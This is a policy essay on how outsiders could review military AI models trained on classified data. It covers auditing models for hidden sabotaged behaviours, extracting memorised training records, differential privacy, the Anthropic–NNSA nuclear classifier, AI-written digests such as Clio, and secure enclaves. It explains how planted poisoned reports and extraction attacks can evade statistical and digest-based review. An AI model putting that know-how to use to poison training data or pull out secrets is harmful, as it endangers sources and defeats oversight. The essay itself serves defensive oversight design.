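Subliminal learning should matter to a military program mainly if an AI model writes, summarizes or labels some of the training records. The reviewer should then ask which records those are and which model was used. The answer would seldom reveal an intelligence source, so a program could give it even to a reviewer who is not allowed to read the records. The reviewer should also test the finished model with the standing instructions that analysts will use, because a trait might not appear without them.

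### A lone reviewer in a compartment

If a program reads in a reviewer, that reviewer could examine the training data and the weights and question the model as much as they like. This is much more access than the losing team had in the 2025 game, and the experiments suggest that having all three is more useful than having only some of them. The results therefore support reading in a reviewer rather than only letting an outsider question the model.

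The main worry is that the reviewer would work alone. Anthropic found that a single AI agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and that pooling the findings of many agents roughly tripled the success rate. People may benefit less from pooling, but a lone person can also get stuck on a wrong theory. If a program can read in only one reviewer, that person could at least write down several competing explanations at the start and test each one.

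The reviewer would also need good tools. The auditor who caught all three saboteurs in two hours used an AI agent to hold 2,100 conversations, too many to hold by hand in that time. Inside a compartment, such an agent would first need approval to run on the classified network. If the program approves only a chat window, the reviewer will still have the training data but will have about the same access to the model as the losing team.

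Most of these auditors knew that there was something to find. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so an agent that found nothing could be sure it had missed one. A military reviewer would not have that assurance, and might become careless after ten sound models in a row or report harmless oddities to justify the effort. The experiments also dealt mostly with deliberate sabotage and hidden behaviors. None tested whether an auditor could find unintentional labeling errors, like those alleged in the Lavender system, which may be the more common problem.

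Officials could use the same experiments to choose reviewers. The models and training data from *AuditBench* are public, so a candidate could practice on them during the wait of about eight months for a clearance. Officials could test the candidate on several unfamiliar models, some of them harmless, and record false alarms as well as successes. They could use each model only once per person, because the test doesn't work on someone who already knows the answer.

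## Testing a finished model without seeing its training data

The simplest way around the conflict would be to keep the training data secret and let an outside reviewer test only the finished model. The auditing experiments suggest that this reviewer would miss a lot. Testing could also expose secrets, because a model can memorize training records in a form that someone can extract, so a reviewer who is not read in might receive a secret in reply to a test question. Whether outsiders can test the model therefore depends on how much training data can be extracted from it, and on how much officials assume can be.

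### How officials classify a trained model

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires models built with classified data to "assume at least the same classification." Officials must also consider a higher classification, because a model that combines many secrets may reveal more than any one of them.

The US rule for intelligence agencies is more flexible. Under *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, each agency's chief AI officer decides whether a model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data" it has been exposed to. If it does, the model's outputs by default take the highest classification and strictest markings of all that data. The agency must also keep the model on computers approved for anything it might reveal.

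One training record can therefore set the default marking for all of a model's output. If 99,999 of 100,000 training reports are Secret and the last comes from a tightly held compartment, even an answer about the weather takes that compartment's marking, and a reviewer would have to be on the compartment's access list to read it. Staff may mark a particular output differently if existing classification guidance supports this.

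If the chief AI officer finds that the model is unlikely to reveal its data, the agency treats its outputs like any comparable document. A reviewer with an ordinary clearance could then test it. The directive calls for guidelines for making this finding, but no public version seems to exist. The chief AI officer also oversees the agency's AI projects, and so has some interest in finding that the model is unlikely to reveal its data.

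The rest of the Pentagon has less guidance. DoD's guide to AI cybersecurity (2025) "does not delve into classification differences," except to refer systems that handle compartmented intelligence to existing policies. In a March 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office, which sets government-wide standards for handling secrets, prohibited staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to unapproved networks but set no rule for classifying a trained model (ISOO, 2026). Classifying a model probably falls to the senior officials who make original classification decisions. DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) already makes them responsible for "classification by compilation," which covers items that are more sensitive together than apart.

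An outside tester might need further approval. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) does not authorize an agency to give outsiders access to a model fine-tuned on the agency's own intelligence. Any proposal to give such access needs separate legal and policy review.

### How much a fine-tuned model gives away

The best recent measurements come from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small models, with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters each, on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that had preceded it in some document. Some of these private details appeared in the training data once, and others 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The researchers then acted as an attacker who could only send messages to the model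 and knew the preceding text but not the private detail.

The attacker almost never recovered details that appeared only once in the training data. When details appeared ten times, the attacker recovered 64.4 percent of them from Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B and 88.1 percent from Google's Gemma-2-2B. From Gemma-3-1B, a newer Google model, the attacker recovered almost none at ten copies but 61.7 percent at 50. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details repeated different numbers of times. The recovery rate rose from zero at one copy to 36 percent at five and 98 percent at 50.

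These rates are worrying because an informant's cover name could easily turn up in 50 intelligence reports. But the experiment repeated whole records word for word, whereas each report would mention the informant in a different sentence. That difference could make the name easier or harder to extract. The researchers had also trained the models to fill in a missing private detail, which probably helped the attacker.

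*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights, are "highly resistant to data extraction attacks." Noor and colleagues also used LoRA but got less reassuring results, so the method of attack may explain much of the difference. The attack in the earlier paper started from an almost empty prompt and collected whatever the model produced, while Noor's attacker already had part of the record. Both results can be right. A casual user is unlikely to stumble on a secret, but a disloyal analyst who has half of a report might be able to get the rest.

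A military model would probably be much larger than these, and size makes the problem worse. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier research consistently shows that larger models memorize more, and after fewer repetitions. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Between 18 and 35 percent of what their attacks produced was correct after fine-tuning, compared with almost none before.

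More training does not reliably remove the secrets. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that a medical model retained about 70 percent of its memorized passages after a further round of fine-tuning. So the last stage that Stackpole describes, in which analysts rank the model's answers, would probably leave much of the memorized intelligence in place.

Fine-tuning can bring out text that ordinary questions do not. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment that extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public service. A reviewer with a copy of the weights could therefore extract more than a reviewer who can only chat with the model, and a failed extraction attempt does not prove that the model is safe to share.

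Noor and colleagues tried three statistical scores that measure how strongly a model has responded to a record. The best had a ranking score of 0.69 for predicting which details the attacker would recover, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That is too weak for a program to rely on to identify vulnerable records and delete them in advance, so the program would have to attempt the extraction itself. It could plant invented cover names in the training data at known frequencies and have a cleared tester try to recover them. The result would give the chief AI officer some evidence for the finding that ODNI requires.

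### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a more systematic defense that mathematically limits how much any one record can change the result. The training software caps how far each example can shift the model's internal numbers, then adds random noise to the combined adjustment, which hides most of the effect of any single record. A number called epsilon measures how strong the protection is, and lower values mean stronger protection.

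At an epsilon of 5, Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, which covered 800 details, four models and three training runs per model. Only 960 of the attempts involved details with 50 copies, so the true recovery rate for those could be as high as about 0.3 percent, even against this one attack. The noise was essential, because with the cap alone the attacker still recovered every detail that appeared 50 times in LLaMA's training data. The attacker also recovered 83.3 percent of the 50-copy details from Gemma-3, compared with 61.7 percent under ordinary training.

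The formal guarantee covers one record at a time and weakens in proportion to the number of copies. For a cover name in 50 records, an epsilon of 5 becomes 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The result at 50 copies is encouraging, but it was observed only for particular attacks and is not mathematically guaranteed.

Private fine-tuning makes the model less capable. The table gives each model's scores out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning and after private fine-tuning. The tasks were sorting news stories by topic, judging how two sentences relate logically, and finding personal details in a text.

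| Model | News topics | Logic | Personal details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9 → 77.8 | 78.8 → 47.4 | 98.9 → 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 73.8 | 99.3 → 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6 → 74.7 | 74.6 → 58.0 | 96.7 → 74.5 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7 → 47.8 | 54.1 → 32.4 | 96.5 → 63.4 |

The logic task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4 is no better than guessing. A well-funded program could probably avoid some of these losses. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 examples for every method to keep the comparison fair, but private training works better with far larger batches. Google Research's *VaultGemma* lists bigger batches, higher computing costs and less stable training among the drawbacks of private training.

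Even with a bigger budget, the noise that hides a single report would also make it hard for the model to learn from that report. This is a problem for intelligence work because the most valuable warning signs may be rare. For the same reason, private training should also reduce the effect of one planted report, but it would protect much less against an adversary who can plant 250.

VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, still appears to be the most prominent large model trained with differential privacy from start to finish. It has 1 billion parameters and was the largest model of its kind with downloadable weights, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) puts its epsilon at 2 and its performance on standard tests near that of GPT-2 XL, from 2019. Google has since turned to helping companies fine-tune models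 privately on their own data, which Sinha discussed in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

Private fine-tuning suits a military program better than training a private model from scratch. It protects only the fine-tuning data, which *VaultGemma* presents as a weakness because the original training text may contain personal information. This matters less for a program that starts from a commercial model, because all its secrets would be in the fine-tuning data. The program would still need private fine-tuning if it started from VaultGemma. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, the attacker recovered 45.8 percent of the details with 50 copies.

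### A separate model for each compartment

A program could also train a separate model on each compartment's data, so that no model is trained on data its users may not see. Full copies of a large model are expensive to store and run, but the add-on weights that LoRA produces are small. An analyst's computer would load the shared commercial model and the add-on for the analyst's compartment. Each add-on would carry only that compartment's markings, and its reviewer would need access only to that compartment.

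The program would then need more reviews, because five compartments mean five add-ons, each with its own data, labels and tests. In the earlier estimate, a program with an expected three qualified reviewers had about a 95 percent chance of having at least one. If each compartment independently has that same chance, the chance that all five have at least one reviewer is about 77 percent. If the expected number is only one per compartment, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

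Combining add-ons requires even more testing. An analyst with access to three compartments may want all three add-ons loaded at once, and add-ons that behave well alone could interact badly. Five add-ons allow 31 combinations, and ten allow 1,023. Testing only the pairs among five add-ons would take ten reviews, and each reviewer would need access to both compartments.

If the program forbids combining add-ons trained on different compartments, it loses much of the reason for training on secrets. A model trained only on intercepted radio messages cannot learn that the messages tend to change a week before satellites photograph ships leaving port. Separate add-ons are therefore a poor choice where the value lies in connections between compartments, though they work well for compartments that have little to do with each other.

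### The nuclear-weapons classifier

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier together without sharing their secrets. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and this one was meant to detect when someone was asking Claude for help with a nuclear weapon.

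The work grew out of earlier tests in which NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. The experts could therefore examine the model directly without revealing what they knew about weapons.

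After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team. It kept the underlying weapons information secret, and Anthropic withheld its users' conversations to protect their privacy.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It could not test the classifier on real conversations with NNSA watching, so it used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides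 repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false alarm rate of almost 4 percent could still flag none of them.

Dangerous conversations are much rarer in real use, so, as with SKYNET's couriers, even a low false alarm rate could mean that most flagged conversations are harmless. After Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier falsely flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged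 test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA could fully check the classifier alone. Anthropic could see whether it followed the list, but would have needed classified knowledge to spot a dangerous topic missing from the list. NNSA's experts had that knowledge but could not search users' conversations for dangerous ones the classifier had missed. Anthropic published no estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous conversations.

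The case is a good precedent for dividing a review between people who hold different secrets, but it was easier than reviewing a military model. NNSA could list what to look for without revealing how to build a weapon. A program that trains a model on intercepted messages may have no such list, because it trains the model partly to find patterns that analysts have not described. The people who marked the test were also from outside the company that built the classifier. If a military program's own staff decided which answers were correct, the test would lose most of its independence.

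### What outside tests can establish

A reviewer without access to the compartment could test a military model in a similar way, by inventing reports about a fictional navy. Someone from another office who has that access would confirm the right answers. The program would then run the model and release only the scores. ODNI's directive seems to allow this if the program's classification guidance treats such scores as less sensitive than the data.

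These tests are well suited to finding faults that do not depend on secret facts. They can show whether the model invents ships that no report mentions, or changes its answer when someone rewords a report without altering its content. The reviewer can repeat them after each update, and the British directive requires tests of both old and new behavior when new training data changes a model. If the model handles 500 invented reports without a mistake, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar reports is below about 0.6 percent.

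Real reports may differ from the invented ones in ways the reviewer cannot know about. The British directive warns that AI "can cue on different features of the data than a human." If a rival navy had misled the model through one radio channel whose existence is secret, as in the earlier example, the reviewer's invented reports would not mention that channel and the model would pass.

Someone inside the program could measure part of this gap by also testing the model on real reports held back from training and releasing both scores. If the model got 96 percent of the invented reports right but only 81 percent of the real ones, the invented reports would be a poor substitute. Similar scores would be only mildly reassuring, because if analysts had labeled the real reports wrongly, as allegedly happened with Lavender, the model could score well by repeating their mistakes.

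The program could also use the same software and settings to train a twin model on unclassified data, such as the commercial satellite imagery that the Pentagon planned to try first. An outside reviewer could inspect all of the twin's records, labels and settings, and try to extract its training data without endangering anyone. This would be a good way to find software bugs, test reports that had slipped into the training data, and careless labeling procedures. It would not reveal whether an adversary had planted reports in the classified data, because the twin would not have trained on that data.

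## What summary statistics can and cannot tell a reviewer

A program that won't let reviewers read its training data could still give them summary statistics, such as how many records came from each kind of source and how often analysts agreed on the labels. Outside experts found most of SKYNET's statistical faults from this kind of information. Planted reports are much harder to find this way because they can be a tiny share of the dataset.

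### What a useful summary would contain

There seems to be no public standard for summarizing a classified training dataset. The nearest official precedent is probably ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which covers written intelligence reports. It requires agencies to describe their sources well enough for readers to judge the sources' "quality and scope," without listing every one. For a model that warns of unusual naval movements, a summary might contain the items in this table.

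| Item | Fault it could expose | Fault it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from each type of source | Heavy reliance on one type, such as intercepted radio messages | False reports spread over several types |
| Dates | Data that ends before the rival navy changed its routines | A biased choice of reports within each month |
| Regions | Waters with too few reports to learn from | Wrong locations inside the reports |
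| Label definitions | A definition of "unusual" that is too broad | Analysts who ignored the definition |
| Share of each label | Too few "unusual" examples | Wrong labels that cancel out |
| Agreement between analysts | Vague definitions or careless work | A mistake that all the analysts share |
| Duplicates | Test reports that are also in the training data | One event reported in different words |
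| Changes since the last version | Records added after the reviewer's approval | Faults present from the start |

Label definitions may be the most practical information to give a reviewer, because they can fit on a page and reveal little about sources. Anyone who read Lavender's definition of a militant could have asked whether it covered staff of the Internal Security Ministry.

Agreement between analysts is easy to report misleadingly. Suppose two analysts each label 95 percent of reports "routine." If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent of reports. An agreement rate of 92 percent is therefore barely better than chance. Statisticians correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. In this example, kappa is (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5),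 or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

If the program's staff choose the statistics, they can leave out the embarrassing ones. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a system that lets outsiders choose instead. In a 2023 trial, researchers wanted to know whether the French video site Dailymotion was promoting suggestive videos. The company put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers invented data for developing their code. The researchers then submitted a question and the code to answer it, and Dailymotion approved both. They learned that the site did not disproportionately promote such videos, without seeing the real data.

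A reviewer could write statistical checks on military data in the same way. But the data owners in these trials could refuse any question, and a military program would presumably want the same right. Someone outside the program should then get a list of the refused questions, because a pattern of refusals would be worth investigating.

### When the summary is itself secret

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a secret relationship that the separate facts do not. A chart of intercepted radio messages by month and region could easily qualify. If the number from one strait falls from 400 a month to zero in June, a reader learns that the United States could listen there and probably lost the ability. Merging the regions would hide this, but the reviewer could no longer see that the model was trained on little recent data from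 that strait.

Readers can often work out small categories left out of a summary by subtracting the published ones from the total. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which covers a tool for summarizing conversations with its chatbot, gives an example. If 70 percent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Readers can also infer individual records by comparing two versions of a summary. If the count of reports from human informants rises from 212 in March to 213 in April, there was probably one new report. This is a problem because changes between versions are among the things a reviewer most needs to see.

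Intelligence agencies already share the substance of secret reports through tearlines, which are portions of a report that leave out sensitive sources and methods so that more people may read them. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive from 2012, requires tearlines to be consistent with the original report. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request. They must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency. A reviewer who wants a summary of training data could use a similar procedure.

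At ten minutes each, writing tearlines for a dataset of 100,000 reports would take one person about eight years, but a random sample of 400 would take about 67 hours. The reviewer could label the sampled tearlines without seeing the original labels, which would be a decent check on the analysts' judgment. Someone outside the program would have to pick the sample.

Tearlines are much less useful against planted reports, because they leave out the source. The directive also lets agencies exclude compartmented information, so some tearlines might be almost empty. For certain threats inside the United States, agencies must add a label such as "potentially credible" if they have a basis for trusting the source. A similar label on training reports would help a little, though an adversary's best deceptions would get the same label.

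The directive also requires agencies to tell the recipients of a tearline when their view of the source's credibility changes, and this rule would probably help more. A training program needs the same warning, because a model trained on an informant's reports does not change when analysts stop believing the informant. A summary could state how many training reports came from sources that agencies have since discredited. That number would reveal little about any one source if the total were large.

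### Small faults in large datasets

In poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt every model. Suppose an adversary has planted that many false reports in a dataset of 100,000. They make up 0.25 percent of the total, so they can shift any share by at most 0.25 percentage points. If 30 percent of the reports should be about submarines, the summary will show between 29.75 and 30.25 percent. Genuine reporting probably varies more than that from month to month.

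A finer breakdown could expose the same 250 reports. If they all arrived through a radio channel that normally supplies 500 reports a year, that channel's count would rise by half. But the compartment exists to protect the list of channels. The adversary could also keep the count at 500 by sending false messages in place of true ones.

Reading records is more effective if the reviewer reads enough of them. A reviewer who draws 100 reports at random has a 22 percent chance of getting at least one of the planted ones, and a reviewer who draws 1,000 has a 92 percent chance. But if the reviewer recognizes only one planted report in ten, reading 1,000 reports gives a 22 percent chance of finding one, the same as reading 100 and recognizing every planted report.

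Statistics can make this reading much more efficient. Suppose a reviewer uses detailed counts to identify a few suspicious channels that together supplied 2,500 reports, including all 250 planted false ones. One in ten reports from those channels is false, so a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false report. This is perhaps the best use of a detailed summary, but the reviewer must be allowed to see both the channel counts and the reports.

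### Why hiding a source also hides planted reports

Officials might want a guarantee that nobody could work out a source from the summary. Differential privacy, which can limit what a model retains from training, can also provide this for published statistics. The usual method is to add random noise to each number. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

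D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one added or removed record. M is the procedure, including the added noise, that turns a dataset into a published summary, and E is any set of possible summaries. The definition therefore limits how much more likely one record can make any result. The limit depends on ε, the privacy budget, which is the same epsilon as in private training. δ is a small allowance for failure and is zero in the calculations below.

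A source usually supplies more than one report, so the program has to hide a group of them. Applying the definition once for each of *k* reports turns e^ε into e^(kε). If a source supplied 250 reports and the budget for the group is 0.5, the budget for each report must be 0.5 / 250, or 0.002.

Suppose a reviewer decides in advance which summaries would be suspicious and raises an alarm if any of them appears. Let α be the chance of an alarm when the data is clean. If an adversary adds *k* false reports, the chance of an alarm is at most e^(kε) × α. If kε is 0.5 and α is 5 percent, that limit is 1.65 × 5, or about 8.2 percent. A reviewer who ignored the summary and raised an alarm at random one time in 20 would catch the false reports 5 percent of the time, which is not much worse.

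The limit is the same whether the 250 reports are true ones from an informant or false ones from an adversary. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that the limit applies to any test on the published result, and that some ways of adding noise limit the tester even further. According to *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (2014), with a small privacy budget the rates of false alarms and missed detections add up to nearly 1. In this example they add up to at least 0.97.

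The limit matters less for larger groups. The table keeps the budget at 0.002 per record and the false alarm rate at 5 percent.

| Planted reports | Highest possible chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.5% |
| 250 | 8.2% |
| 500 | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.9% |
| 1,500 | 95.3% |

In the last row, e^(kε) × α is just over 100 percent, so the figure comes from a second limit, 1 − e^(−kε) × (1 − α), which follows from applying the definition to the chance of no alarm. These figures are ceilings, and a real test may do worse. If the summary gave one noisy count of reports from the affected channel, a reviewer who somehow knew the exact number of genuine reports would detect 1,500 planted ones about 75 percent of the time.

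A reviewer can still easily see broad faults. At this budget, the noise in a count would usually be less than 1,500 reports, or 1.5 percent of the dataset. If 97 percent of the labels were "routine" and the reviewer had expected 80 percent, the noise could not explain the difference. But separate breakdowns by date, region, source and label would have to share the budget. Splitting it equally among the four would raise the usual noise in each count to as much as 6,000 reports, and every new version of the summary would use more of the budget.

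*The Test of Tests* (2023) gives a more optimistic result. With a budget of 1, a private version of any standard statistical test needs at most five times as much data as the ordinary version to have the same 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. A dataset of 100,000 reports would often be large enough for that. However, a budget of 1 per record protects single reports, not a source that wrote 250 of them. To protect whole sources at that level, the test would have to treat each source as one data point. If every source had supplied 250 reports, there would be only 400 data points.

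A program could also protect single reports and accept that larger groups might be detectable. With a privacy budget of 0.5 per record, the noise in a count would usually be no more than six, so 250 extra reports from one channel would be obvious, but so would 250 reports from one informant.

Officials could give exact statistics to a reviewer with an ordinary clearance and rely on a nondisclosure agreement, as they do with many other secrets, rather than demand a mathematical guarantee. That seems reasonable for label definitions and broad totals, where a leak would do limited harm. If they choose differential privacy, someone competent should check the software and the privacy budget. NIST published final guidelines for judging such guarantees in 2025. It describes the technology as relatively mature, with the Census Bureau among its users, but warns that a lack of standards can make it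 hard to use effectively.

### Weaker guarantees for unusual records

Anomaly detection, the search for records unlike the rest, has the same problem. Okada, Fukuchi and Kakizaki (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call finding outliers and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks." They release the number of outliers in each part of the data instead of the outliers themselves. These counts could direct a reviewer to a suspicious part, but they are differentially private, so the limit on detection still applies.

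Other researchers have weakened the guarantee. *DPOAD* (2022) applies the full protection to only a specified percentage of the data. *PCOR* (2021) is meant to describe the context in which a particular record is unusual. It found the ordinary definition too strict for detecting outliers, so its guarantee holds in full only between datasets in which that record stands out in exactly the same contexts.

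These methods may work well for bank fraud or faulty sensors, where investigators want to expose the unusual records. In intelligence, the most unusual record may be the one that most needs protection. An informant inside the rival navy's headquarters would probably write reports unlike any others in the dataset, and a weaker guarantee for outliers could expose them. A competent adversary would make false reports look ordinary, so those reports would keep the stronger protection.

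*Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning* (2021) takes the opposite approach, describing a variant that protects outliers more than ordinary records. That would suit the informant, but it would make any unusual planted reports even harder to find. None of these definitions can distinguish a rare true report from a rare false one, since that depends on facts outside the dataset. They are better suited to finding accidental damage, such as garbled translations or impossible dates, in sources that are not very sensitive.

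### Digests written by AI

Statistics leave out most of what the reports contain. An AI model could instead read every report inside the compartment and write a description for the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar use of AI in audits of AI companies, to "summarize or paraphrase information in a way that removes sensitive details." They list it among several techniques to develop and do not rely on it alone. The second of their four assurance levels already gives auditors part of the training data.

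The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, a model records the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar conversations. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or users. Another model then writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

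Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than the cost of eight years of writing tearlines.

Clio can also reveal patterns that no single record would show. It once grouped many accounts' requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together. Planted reports that all made the same false claim might stand out similarly. An adversary who varied the claims would have a better chance of scattering the reports among ordinary groups.

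Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, even if it is very serious, and cannot prove that something is absent. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, the task most like looking for planted reports. For this task, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and trusts only a few authorized staff with the greater access to results.

Liu and colleagues built Urania, which produces digests with differential privacy. It adds noise to the size of each group of records and skips the group if the noisy size is too small. In each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each record in a sample, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any records. The privacy guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions, but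 a small set of planted records would probably be missing from the digest. If an empty group passes the size test by chance, Urania gives it random keywords, so a digest could describe records that don't exist.

Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy and found that planted records could make its digests leak private information and that AI auditing missed major leaks. Anthropic has had better results from an audit of digests it had already screened, in which specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. They did, however, link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording.

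Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially, so that the wording of such projects is less likely to show. A military program would have a similar reason, since distinctive wording could reveal a surveillance system. Larger minimum groups would also make small sets of planted reports harder to see.

### Who checks the summarizer

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 trial in which the company let three outside research groups study Claude's users through Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Each group wrote its own questions and received digests of about 250,000 conversations, but none could read the conversations. A reviewer who gets only a digest of military training data is in much the same position.

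The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and Anthropic found that mistakes were "hard to catch" because no one could read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault. A military program that tested its summarizer only on unclassified reports could have the same problem.

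Anthropic advised the researchers that if a question requires Claude to find a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Summaries tend to exaggerate, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice." The accuracy figures in the original Clio paper cover only conversation topics, not judgments about behavior. A reviewer who asks which reports look planted is asking for a judgment, and should at least let the model answer that nothing looks wrong.

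Someone who can read the records therefore has to compare the digest with them. If they check 300 random reports and the digest has described every one correctly, they can be 95 percent confident that its overall error rate is below 1 percent. This is still poor evidence about planted reports, because a digest could misdescribe all 250 of them and have an error rate of only 0.25 percent.

A more useful test would be to plant known false reports, as officials could do to test a human reviewer, and see whether the digest mentions them. The tester should repeat it with a model from another company, in case the first model tends to miss certain kinds of false report. The test might take days rather than the months needed for a full review, but it requires the same access to the compartment. If a program offers a digest because it refuses to read in any outsider, nobody independent could run the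 test.

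## Trials of secure enclaves for confidential review

If a reviewer's software checks the training data for them, security officers need to know that the software cannot leak secrets, and the reviewer needs to know that the checks ran as written and the results were not made up. A secure enclave, a processor mode that shuts out even the machine's operator, can help with both. Engineers have tried enclaves in evaluations of AI models, though apparently not yet to inspect training data.

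### How an enclave works

The operator of an ordinary server controls everything on it. A dishonest cloud company could read a customer's data while the processor works on it, or run a different program from the one the customer chose and send back invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against this.

Chip manufacturers such as Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturers also publish certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

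When someone starts an enclave, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who opened the machine and read that memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

As the enclave starts up, it measures each layer of software before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs a report of all the hashes, and this signed report is the attestation.

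Before sending any data, each user compares the fingerprints in the report with those of the software they have agreed to trust. If the software is public and always compiles to the same file, users can rebuild it and compute the correct fingerprints themselves. They also supply a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. If the fingerprints and the number match, they send their data through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The enclave runs the agreed program, sends the output to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

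Attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is safe. If the agreed software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change the code. Engineers therefore have to remove such features and restrict outgoing messages. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which keeps its lowest-level code secret, and assume that it will not conspire with the operator.

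Two parties who distrust each other can share an enclave. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. Both millionaires read a short program that compares two numbers and then deletes them. They check that the enclave is running that program, and then each enters their bank balance.

The problem is harder if the parties also want to hide their code. Even secret code consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The proposed solution therefore uses a tool to confirm that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

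### The 2024 pilot

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested confidential review in a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. Both sides supplied public material instead of real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers.

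Each side also provided a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the original. Both sides approved the code and sent their material to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The results went only to the researcher who had started the run.

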